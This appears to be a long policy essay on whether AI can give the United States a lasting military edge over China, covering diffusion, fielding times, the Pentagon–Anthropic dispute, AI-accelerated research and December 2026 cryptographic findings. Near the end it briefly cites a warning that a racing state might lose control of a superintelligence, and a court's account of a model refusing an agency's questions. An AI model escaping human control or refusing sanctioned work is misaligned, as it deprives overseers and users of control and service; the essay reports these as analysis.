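Geography complicates China's manufacturing advantage. A small drone with a range of a few miles is useless to a force that has to carry it across the Pacific. But an invasion of Taiwan would send Chinese ships across about a hundred miles of water, where drone boats could attack them. Large numbers of cheap weapons could therefore help Taiwan defend itself, if they were already on the island. Neither Taiwan nor the United States could count on Chinese parts once war started. China's manufacturing would matter less in the first weeks than in later months, after both sides had used up their stockpiles.

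If AI changed the balance in this contest at all, it would weaken the American position. If similar AI on both sides makes large numbers of cheap weapons more valuable, the United States would again have to offset a rival's greater numbers, and AI would no longer give it a way to do so.

### Fighting better with the same technology

Scharre notes that most wars are between opponents with similar technology. Stephen Biddle found that the technology gap in the land wars he studied averaged under three years. Such a small gap can hardly explain the very one-sided results these wars often had.

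Biddle attributes this to differences in how well armies practise what he calls the modern system: spreading out, using cover, and combining small-unit movement with fire that keeps the enemy's heads down. An army that does this well exposes much less of itself to enemy weapons, while one that cannot suffers more with every improvement in their range and explosive power. The gap between skilled and unskilled armies has therefore widened over time, but fights between two skilled armies have changed surprisingly little.

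Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book *Military Power*, objects that Biddle treats Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918, as a success for skilled troops even though Germany lost the war a few months later. Most military historians think the German army fought better than its opponents in both world wars, but that Allied material superiority and bad German strategy outweighed this advantage. A more skilful American force could likewise win battles against China and still lose a long war decided by production.

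Applying a gap measured in years to AI is also risky, because AI changes much faster than tanks did. A leading Chinese model trailed by eight months in the US government's tests, which is negligible on Biddle's scale, yet it was far less likely to solve a given task. How much such a lag would matter in war depends on how much military work is hard enough to need the better model. Sorting reports usually doesn't need it, but finding a new flaw in an enemy's network may.

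The German victory over France in 1940 is the usual example of a side winning because it used its weapons better. France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many of theirs had thicker armour and better guns. The Germans put their tanks into divisions with their own infantry, artillery and radios and sent them deep behind the French lines, while the French had spread many of theirs among the infantry to support it. Even so, General Lesley McNair, who commanded the US Army's ground forces, wrote to the army chief of staff in 1943 that the German breakthrough had been an aberration and that tanks should support infantry.

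During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Air Force and Army operated the same kind of drone differently. The Air Force flew its drones by satellite from bases in the United States, so its operators could work continuously. The Army sent its operators overseas with the troops, so at any time about two-thirds of them were at home between deployments and not flying. Scharre attributes the Army's choice to a feeling that soldiers shouldn't telecommute to war. But the Army let enlisted soldiers control drones, while the Air Force insisted on pilots, and the Army accepted automatic take-off and landing earlier.

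### What electricity suggests about AI

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a theory of why such differences in use last, based on how armed forces adopted electricity. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, finds many kinds of uses across the economy, and delivers its full benefit only when other technologies change along with it. Factories gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

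Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet had director firing, in which a central officer aims and fires all the guns together. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had radio sets in 1900, and Germany fully equipped its air force with radio only in 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea, where captains out of contact with land had been free to make their own decisions.

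People also guessed wrong about how electricity would change war. Magazines predicted rays that would destroy armies, and as late as 1904 Bradley Fiske, one of the US Navy's best electrical inventors, wrote that radio had no military use. Electricity's main military effect was on communications. Ding and Dafoe infer that AI will probably matter more in logistics, intelligence and planning than in any single weapon.

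They mainly disagree with the view that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries, which Horowitz put forward as one of two scenarios. They argue that a military has to apply a general-purpose technology like electricity in hundreds of places, so buying a dynamo is not enough. It also needs a civilian economy full of people and companies that already know how to use the technology. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

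They test it by comparing Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military was interested in electricity and used it well in some areas. It made advanced electric mines, and in 1904 it jammed Japanese radio signals, the first such attack in war. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and the war cut off its imports of transformers and measuring instruments. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio. The Germans captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much larger electrical industry, became very good at intercepting German signals.

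Russia was generally poorer than Britain, but that cannot fully explain all this. Ding and Dafoe point to submarines, which have few uses outside war. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best classes were as good as foreign ones. But the Russian submarines depended on German engines and suffered when the war stopped deliveries, which complicates the comparison. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that a single historical case is limited evidence.

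They calculate that if AI follows electricity's schedule, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it will reach its full military effect around the 2050s. That date is probably too late. Giving an officer a language model doesn't require rewiring a building, and they also mention evidence that newer technologies take less time to raise productivity. But reorganisation was often the slow part of electrification, and software does not obviously make that any faster.

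The theory gives good reason to expect a lasting American lead over most countries, but much less reason to expect one over China, which has little in common with tsarist Russia and has a large AI industry a few months behind the American one. Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. If AI also makes factories more productive, the country with the most factories may benefit most.

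### How a head start can disappear

A military benefits from an early model only once it has put the model to use. The usable head start is therefore the lead in access minus any extra time that the leader needs to field the system:

usable head start = lead in access − (leader's fielding time − rival's fielding time)

Suppose the United States gets a model six months before China does, and China then takes 12 months to field a system that uses it. If the United States takes nine months to field its own, its lead grows to nine months. If it takes 24, Chinese forces get their system six months before American forces do.

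A lead in models is worth less when programmes take longer. According to Ruzic, American defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. If the United States needed five years to build a system and China needed four and a half, the six-month American lead in models would be gone. A ten percent difference in speed between two bureaucracies would not be surprising.

The formula treats fielding as a one-time event, but a military with a working system can replace the model inside it much more quickly than it built the rest. Once both countries have built their systems, the relevant fielding time is how long each takes to test and install a new model. If both took a month, the country with earlier access would keep its full six-month lead in every generation. This is the best case for the value of a short lead, and it depends on software that lets users change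 models easily and officials who approve the changes promptly.

### How fast the United States is adopting AI

The American military has used language models in a war, and as far as anyone knows no other military has used them on a similar scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped planners in the Iran campaign rank targets and choose groups of aircraft and weapons for each strike, even as commanders redirected warplanes to new targets in flight. But nobody has published a comparison with how the same staff would have done without it, and the United States did not achieve its objectives. When Scharre wrote, the Iranian government was still in power and controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. So although the war is good evidence that the military can use such a system, it gives little reason to think that using one decides wars.

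Everyday use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for language models, has spread very quickly. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million a day six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The platform began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the start of September (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Weekly counts are usually higher than daily ones, so these figures don't show how much use grew over the summer. Still, about two-thirds of the 3 million people with access used the platform in a single week, nine months after it opened, which is faster than electricity spread through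 any navy.

The number of users is a poor measure of how people use AI, because someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts as much as someone who uses AI to rebuild a unit's planning process. Scharre proposes that the Pentagon also track how much computing power it has and uses, how many tokens people consume, and whether AI has made particular tasks faster or more accurate.

A few such results exist. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. The team that built it worked alongside the soldiers in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, then asked them to help other units adopt it. Another of the team's agents cut a reporting process for the World Cup security task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the officer who leads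 the team, who naturally mentioned successes. Still, they fit what happened when factories adopted electric motors, because the time savings came from people who understood a particular job and redesigned it.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is meant to speed this up. Besides its rule on sharing data, it set up a "barrier removal board" that meets monthly and can waive any restriction not written into law. But removing a slow approval process does not make officers trust a system or give up work they regard as theirs.

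### What is known about Chinese adoption

China's military calls its plan for AI "intelligentization". It is the third stage of the military's modernisation, after mechanisation, meaning modern weapons in large numbers, and the adoption of networks and digital data. Xi Jinping wants the armed forces to be world-class by the middle of the century. Fu Wanjuan, a Chinese military professor, has written that AI should help create a "new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. This amounts to an offset strategy in which the United States is the country that falls behind.

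*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in Chinese military journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Most were about using AI to speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Many others were about logistics, such as managing stores and delivering supplies to the front. The writers also complained that the military lacked data and good algorithms, and that its decision-makers did not understand AI well enough.

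American officers make similar complaints about their own military. The Chinese complaints are a little more credible than boasts would be, because a military journal has no obvious reason to invent weaknesses, although an author who wants research funding might exaggerate them. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what units actually do, and they also looked at news reports of real systems. Their evidence stops in July 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before China had the war with Iran to study.

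Ruzic thinks China has the better institutions, because American rules separate commercial and military development more than Chinese rules do, and Chinese officials can set technical standards directly and support AI whether or not there is a war. He cites a Chinese exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026 in which uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted as a group. He also describes articles in the PLA Daily that treat the time Western militaries spend on human review and certification as a weakness to attack.

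Ruzic concedes that he is inferring how Chinese institutions work from what outsiders can see. An exercise staged near a large city is also partly a show. His account is hard to reconcile with the articles that Wang and colleagues read, whose writers seem far from confident. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have not had to find out which of their methods work. The public evidence suggests that the United States is ahead in everyday use of AI and in combat experience with it. But the usable head start depends on how long each country takes to field a complete system, and the evidence is too thin to show which takes longer.

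### Dependence on private companies

The American military gets its best models from companies that can refuse its terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks. The Pentagon later insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

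On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

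The courts have split over the case, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court did not require hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic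 had resolved the refusals in question and, as of 13 November, was challenging the decision.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both have a serious argument. A commander cannot base plans on a tool that may stop working for reasons he does not control. But if Anthropic was right that its models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, removing the limits would not have made them work. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it still had AI without Anthropic, but it lost any advantage Claude had over the alternatives. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, asking the court to reconsider, cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos for its hacking ability. If the next-best American model is a few months behind in some field, excluding the best one sets the Pentagon back by about as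 much as its whole lead over China.

The dispute also led more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI to sign a letter urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and in April over 600 Google employees asked the company to keep its models out of classified work altogether. If the industrial dependency hypothesis is right, this opposition may do more long-term harm than losing one supplier, because the military needs thousands of ordinary engineers who are willing to help it adapt commercial AI. Chinese engineers and companies have much less freedom to refuse, which makes them more dependable suppliers, though not necessarily better ones.

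### Whether methods spread too

Using similar AI better than rivals can give a lasting advantage only if they do not learn to use it the same way. Other armies learned from the Prussians, and by 1943 the Soviet Union was conducting large armoured offensives. Methods can spread very fast between armies fighting each other. Russian specialists took apart captured Bumblebee drones, which can complete an attack autonomously, and wrote reports on them. The makers of the Lancet respond within weeks to problems that operators report.

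Armies at peace learn more slowly and cannot use some of what they see. Ruzic believes that others could copy several of Ukraine's practices, such as placing engineers with combat units and tying contracts to results in battle. But Ukrainians also accept risks and shortcuts that no peacetime procurement office would allow, because their country's existence is under threat.

Biddle's work suggests that a method can be public for decades and remain hard to adopt. Any officer can read about the essentials of his modern system, which date from the last years of the First World War, but many armies still cannot carry them out. Doing so requires long training and leaders who trust junior officers to act on their own, and some governments regard such independence as dangerous. This supports Work's belief that an authoritarian rival would struggle to copy the American way of fighting. But some authoritarian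 armies have mastered the modern system, including the German army Biddle uses as an example.

AI might make skill easier to acquire. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether China uses more advanced AI to make up for weaknesses its military sees in its commanding officers. A model that could suggest a sound plan to a mediocre officer, and explain the flaws in the officer's own plan, would supply some of the judgement that now takes years of training and experience. China would have that model within months of the United States, and it has more to gain if its officers really are worse.

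## Whether a short lead could grow into lasting superiority

China can expect good military AI within months of the United States only if the gap between the two countries stays about as wide as it is now. Some prominent writers on AI expect it to widen. Unlike a missile or a stealth aircraft, AI can help develop better versions of itself, so a country could use a lead of a few months to pull further ahead. Its rivals would then stop catching up, and the sceptics' main premise would no longer hold.

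These writers expect the process to end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals and stay ahead. An offset is much more modest. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so human researchers no longer limit its pace.
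2. The leader has the best AI for this work, so its followers fall further behind.
3. The leader turns its superior AI into weapons, defences or hacking ability that nobody else can match.
4. It uses these, or threatens to, before its rivals can respond, and stops their AI programmes.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. He expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones and missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Once an American victory was certain, he wrote, the United States should offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of the technology in return for limits on its spread.

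Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share much of this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But they think rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, so they do not recommend a race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written more cautiously that democracies may be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

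In an early version of this argument, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds of development. TechCrunch reported the prediction, which came from a pitch to investors. In December 2026 the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. The later rounds are still to come, but the leaders are not starting them with the kind of lead Anthropic described.

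### What a lag of a few months amounts to

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as a follower can.

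The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 6.5 months over the whole record and 4.3 months for models since 2023.

| Lag | Doubling every 6.5 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
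| 18 months | 7 times | 18 times | 32 times |

A constant lag in time can also produce a growing absolute gap in capability. The best public models can now do tasks up to 27 hours long. On the current trend, a follower three months behind would manage about 15 hours, a gap of 12 hours. If both kept doubling every 3.6 months, a year later the leader would manage 272 hours and the follower 153, a gap of 119 hours. The follower would still be three months behind, and the leader's tasks would still be 1.8 times as long. The gap in hours grows because both are improving exponentially, so its growth does not show that the leader is pulling away.

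None of these factors measures military power, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long will not make a military ten times as effective. METR's tasks are largely software problems, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they are well defined and self-contained, unlike most problems in war. The measurements are also noisy. Lee cites an estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of about 13, which is larger than the factor of ten for a twelve-month lag.

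Models do worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also do worse at ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's best result at about the same success rate was for tasks several times that long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. But OpenAI's figure was 23 percent in March, so performance on real work is also improving quickly.

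Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no scale of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much difference this would make to anything else. The difference could be very small, or it could arrive all at once. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a military trap, a move that looks attractive until its consequences appear, say, nine decisions later. A planner who can look eight decisions ahead walks into the trap, while one who can look ten ahead can set it. Going from three decisions to six would not help a planner avoid the trap or set it.

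### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Some direct evidence now supports the first step of the argument. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and their estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

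Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Even if it is right, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45 percent unchanged. The accelerated part then takes about 5 percent of the original total time and the unchanged part still takes 45 percent, so the overall speed roughly doubles. Even if AI did its part instantly, the overall speed would rise only to about 2.2 times the original.

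A runaway acceleration therefore requires AI to take over the remaining work too. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. It still describes people as central to its research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessment relied on.

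### Whether followers would fall further behind

Faster research helps the leader pull away only if its followers do not speed up as well. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's pace doubles and the follower's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one. The follower now needs 15 months to reach where the leader is now. If the length of the tasks the follower's AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's AI can complete tasks about 18 times as long.

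Most published estimates would understate this gap because they measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In the example, that was only seven and a half months ago.

Something close to this example has happened. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, when Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at three months. If the followers had kept their old pace, the lag should have grown to about seven and a half months by October 2026. On public tests, which make Chinese models look better than they are, it was two or three months that autumn. Either the followers sped up nearly as much as Anthropic did, or much of Anthropic's extra progress is in models that nobody outside the company can test.

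The second explanation is at least partly right. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Followers cannot distil the internal models because Anthropic does not sell access to them.

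Followers can also automate their own research once their models are good enough. If a follower goes through the same acceleration three months after the leader, it will never be more than three months behind, although at the steepest point those three months will mean a much larger gap in capability than they do now. To stay ahead permanently, the leader needs something the follower cannot copy or build later.

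Methods for speeding up AI development are unlikely to be enough to make a lead last. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions by saying that the details could give others "a road map" to go faster. Anthropic would have little reason to hide methods that its rivals could not use. Theft is also a bigger danger than with other military technology, because a stolen model that can do AI research would give the thief much of its makers' skill.

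Compute is harder to copy. Once AI does most of the research, a country's supply of chips limits how many AI researchers it can run. The median OpenAI researcher already uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether a country with ten times its rival's AI compute would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. If it would, American export controls could eventually slow China's rate of progress instead of only delaying it, though they have not clearly done so yet. This is the best reason to think that an American lead could grow. The advantage would depend on China remaining short of chips, and a Chinese AI able to design better chips or chip-making machines would help end the shortage.

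Horowitz judged in 2018 that one country was unlikely to gain so large a lead. Later evidence on how AI spreads supports him, since several companies in two countries now make models within months of one another. Evidence on the pace of progress makes his judgement less secure. He was writing mainly about narrow programs, which could not do the research for their successors, whereas Anthropic's models probably account for most of a doubling in the speed of its research. His conclusion is still more likely right than wrong, largely because the last two steps of the argument for such a lead are weaker than the first two.

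### Turning better AI into weapons

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon grants that AI might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm. But he argues that people would still have to build factories, make thousands of small production decisions, and train a military to use the swarm. Many of these decisions set people and organisations with different interests against each other, and greater intelligence does not remove those conflicts.

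These delays would give a follower time to learn the same things. If new weapons take the United States five years to field and China's AI is a year behind, China's AI could produce a similar design four years before the American weapon is ready. Aschenbrenner argues that AI would also run robot factories, causing an industrial explosion. But somebody has to build the first robots and factories, and China starts with more manufacturing capacity.

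Pruet and colleagues describe what might happen if science moved much faster than procurement. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of normal progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the US Navy plans had gone on its first deployment. That would alarm any country that relies on its submarines being hard to find. However, a better theory of detection could not be used to find submarines until someone had built the sensors and spread them across an ocean, which would involve the usual delays of making physical products.

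A lead in AI could become a military advantage much faster in hacking, which needs no factory. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that it would at first limit the most powerful functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fearon concedes that a country could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if its AI could disable an enemy's command networks and remove every enemy intrusion from its own, but he does not know whether this is realistic. The defender can also use AI to look for the flaws an attacker would exploit, though it would have to find and fix them before the attack.

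### Overcoming a nuclear-armed rival

To overcome China or Russia, the country ahead in AI would have to destroy nearly all of their nuclear weapons before they could fire them, or stop nearly all of those they fired. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike has to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment, and thousands of pieces of hardware have to work the first time. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so an AI might be very good at estimating the chance of success and still have no data to show that its estimate was right.

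The defender can also cheaply make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, moving launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by sea or smuggled in by truck. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

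Other advantages count for little against a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, yet invading it is still too dangerous for the United States to attempt. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, where size and skill decide the winner, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Much better AI would make a country stronger in a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis it could still lose to a rival that cared more about the outcome.

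Timing is a weak point in Fearon's argument. Countermeasures take time to build, just as new weapons do, so a sudden advance could leave a rival too little time to respond. But existing arsenals are large and dispersed, and an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's largest cities. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though one could prove almost any conclusion about AI by assuming such powers.

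The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from making a bomb. The precedent is imperfect because the American arsenal was too small to guarantee victory, but a future president might also hesitate to threaten a major war over a rival's data centres.

The argument also assumes that the winner controls its own AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that rushed to build superintelligence might lose control of it, in which case the advantage would belong to the AI. They add that a race has at most one winner, which might not be the United States.

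### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Codebreaking avoids several of these objections. A country that could secretly read its rivals' messages could gain a great deal without building new factories or attacking anyone. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist attack by quantum computers.

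Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries a significant threat. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A few people in one country therefore knew of a potentially very powerful capability before that country's rivals did, as far as anyone knows. This is close to what the dominance argument predicts.

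Secrets of this kind have sometimes lasted. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before outsiders published the idea. But very few people were looking then. In 2026 two competing companies made their discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a laboratory with a sufficiently capable model and enough compute will probably find such weaknesses if it looks. The companies seem to agree, since they point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

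The evidence is limited because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, or exactly when. Two American laboratories that hire from the same pool of researchers are also more alike than either is like a Chinese one. A Chinese laboratory would have to match their unreleased models, which may take longer than matching the public ones, but it now knows that there is something to find.

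The government responded by urging everyone to move to the newer standards, which gives up much of whatever advantage secrecy might have offered. Perhaps American agencies can still exploit the weaknesses in the meantime, but nobody outside can tell. Any such opportunity will last only until users replace the old cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, whereas American and British officials had been aiming for the start of 2031. A rival whose models are even a year behind could find the weaknesses while many organisations still use the old systems.

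The replacements may not be safe forever either. Anthropic separately used unreleased models to find a theoretical attack on the mathematical problems behind two of the new standards. The attack works only for keys far larger than anyone uses, but the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in that type of mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). The country with the best AI might therefore get several short periods in which only it could read some of its rivals' messages.

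Moving to new standards does not protect messages that someone has already copied. If the weaknesses prove practical to exploit, the first country to exploit them could read years of its rivals' stored communications, and it would keep what it learned after everyone had changed systems. But a follower that made the same discovery a year later could read its own stored copies of the leader's messages, most of which would be only a year older than when the leader made its discovery.

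## What rapid diffusion does to arms racing

American officials have talked of an AI arms race with China for years, though a lead that rivals will close within months seems a poor reason for one. Strictly defined, an arms race is a contest in which countries raise their military spending unusually fast in reaction to each other. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a numerical test in 1979. Defence budgets normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grew by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 or 25. The countries also had to be roughly comparable in strength, and the growth had to come from their rivalry rather than domestic causes. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic example.

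A security dilemma is a broader idea than an arms race and doesn't require a surge in spending. It arises when the steps a country takes to make itself safer make other countries less safe, as the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978. These steps can make sense, since a weakened rival may decide not to attack. But the rival may also respond in kind, which leaves both countries poorer and no safer, and sometimes less safe than before. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither side a significant advantage.

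### Spending and testing

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre applied Wallace's test to military AI and concluded that there was no arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition".

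A small share does not rule out an arms race, because Wallace's test concerns growth. If AI's share rose from 0.7 to 1 percent over five years, AI spending grew about 7 percent a year faster than the whole budget, which would bring it to around Wallace's threshold. But both shares are rough estimates, and Wallace measured entire defence budgets, where doubling an item that makes up 1 percent of the budget raises the total by only 1 percent.

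Much of what happened in 2026 also doesn't show up in defence budgets. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon would draw on "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital" to get more computing power, according to the department. The growth of defence spending also doesn't reflect the spread of GenAI.mil to two million weekly users.

Most scholars agree with Scharre about AI as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" because AI has so many uses besides weapons, though several accept that a broader technology race could include an arms race in military AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think such a race is already visible. They argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds, and that China, Russia, Iran and North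 Korea share what they learn. With their method, they can judge the direction of the effect but not its size, so they cannot show whether military competition has reached the level Wallace had in mind.

Scharre's other conclusion in 2021 was that competition could push armed forces to field AI before they had tested it properly. Militaries accept a good deal of risk, and accidents caused nearly a third of American service deaths between 2006 and 2020. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent inadequate testing. The F-35 took 25 years to get from conception to first deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

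The Osprey's developers were rushing to meet a funding deadline rather than to beat a foreign competitor, so the example shows that haste is dangerous but not that rivalry causes it. Hegseth's January speech is better evidence of pressure from rivals. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, and told officials to measure how fast AI projects reached their users. He also said the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. This policy creates the incentive that Scharre warned about, though nobody has shown that it led the military to field an unsafe system. Slow testing can also lead to deaths if it keeps a useful system from troops.

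### Racing to be first and racing to keep up

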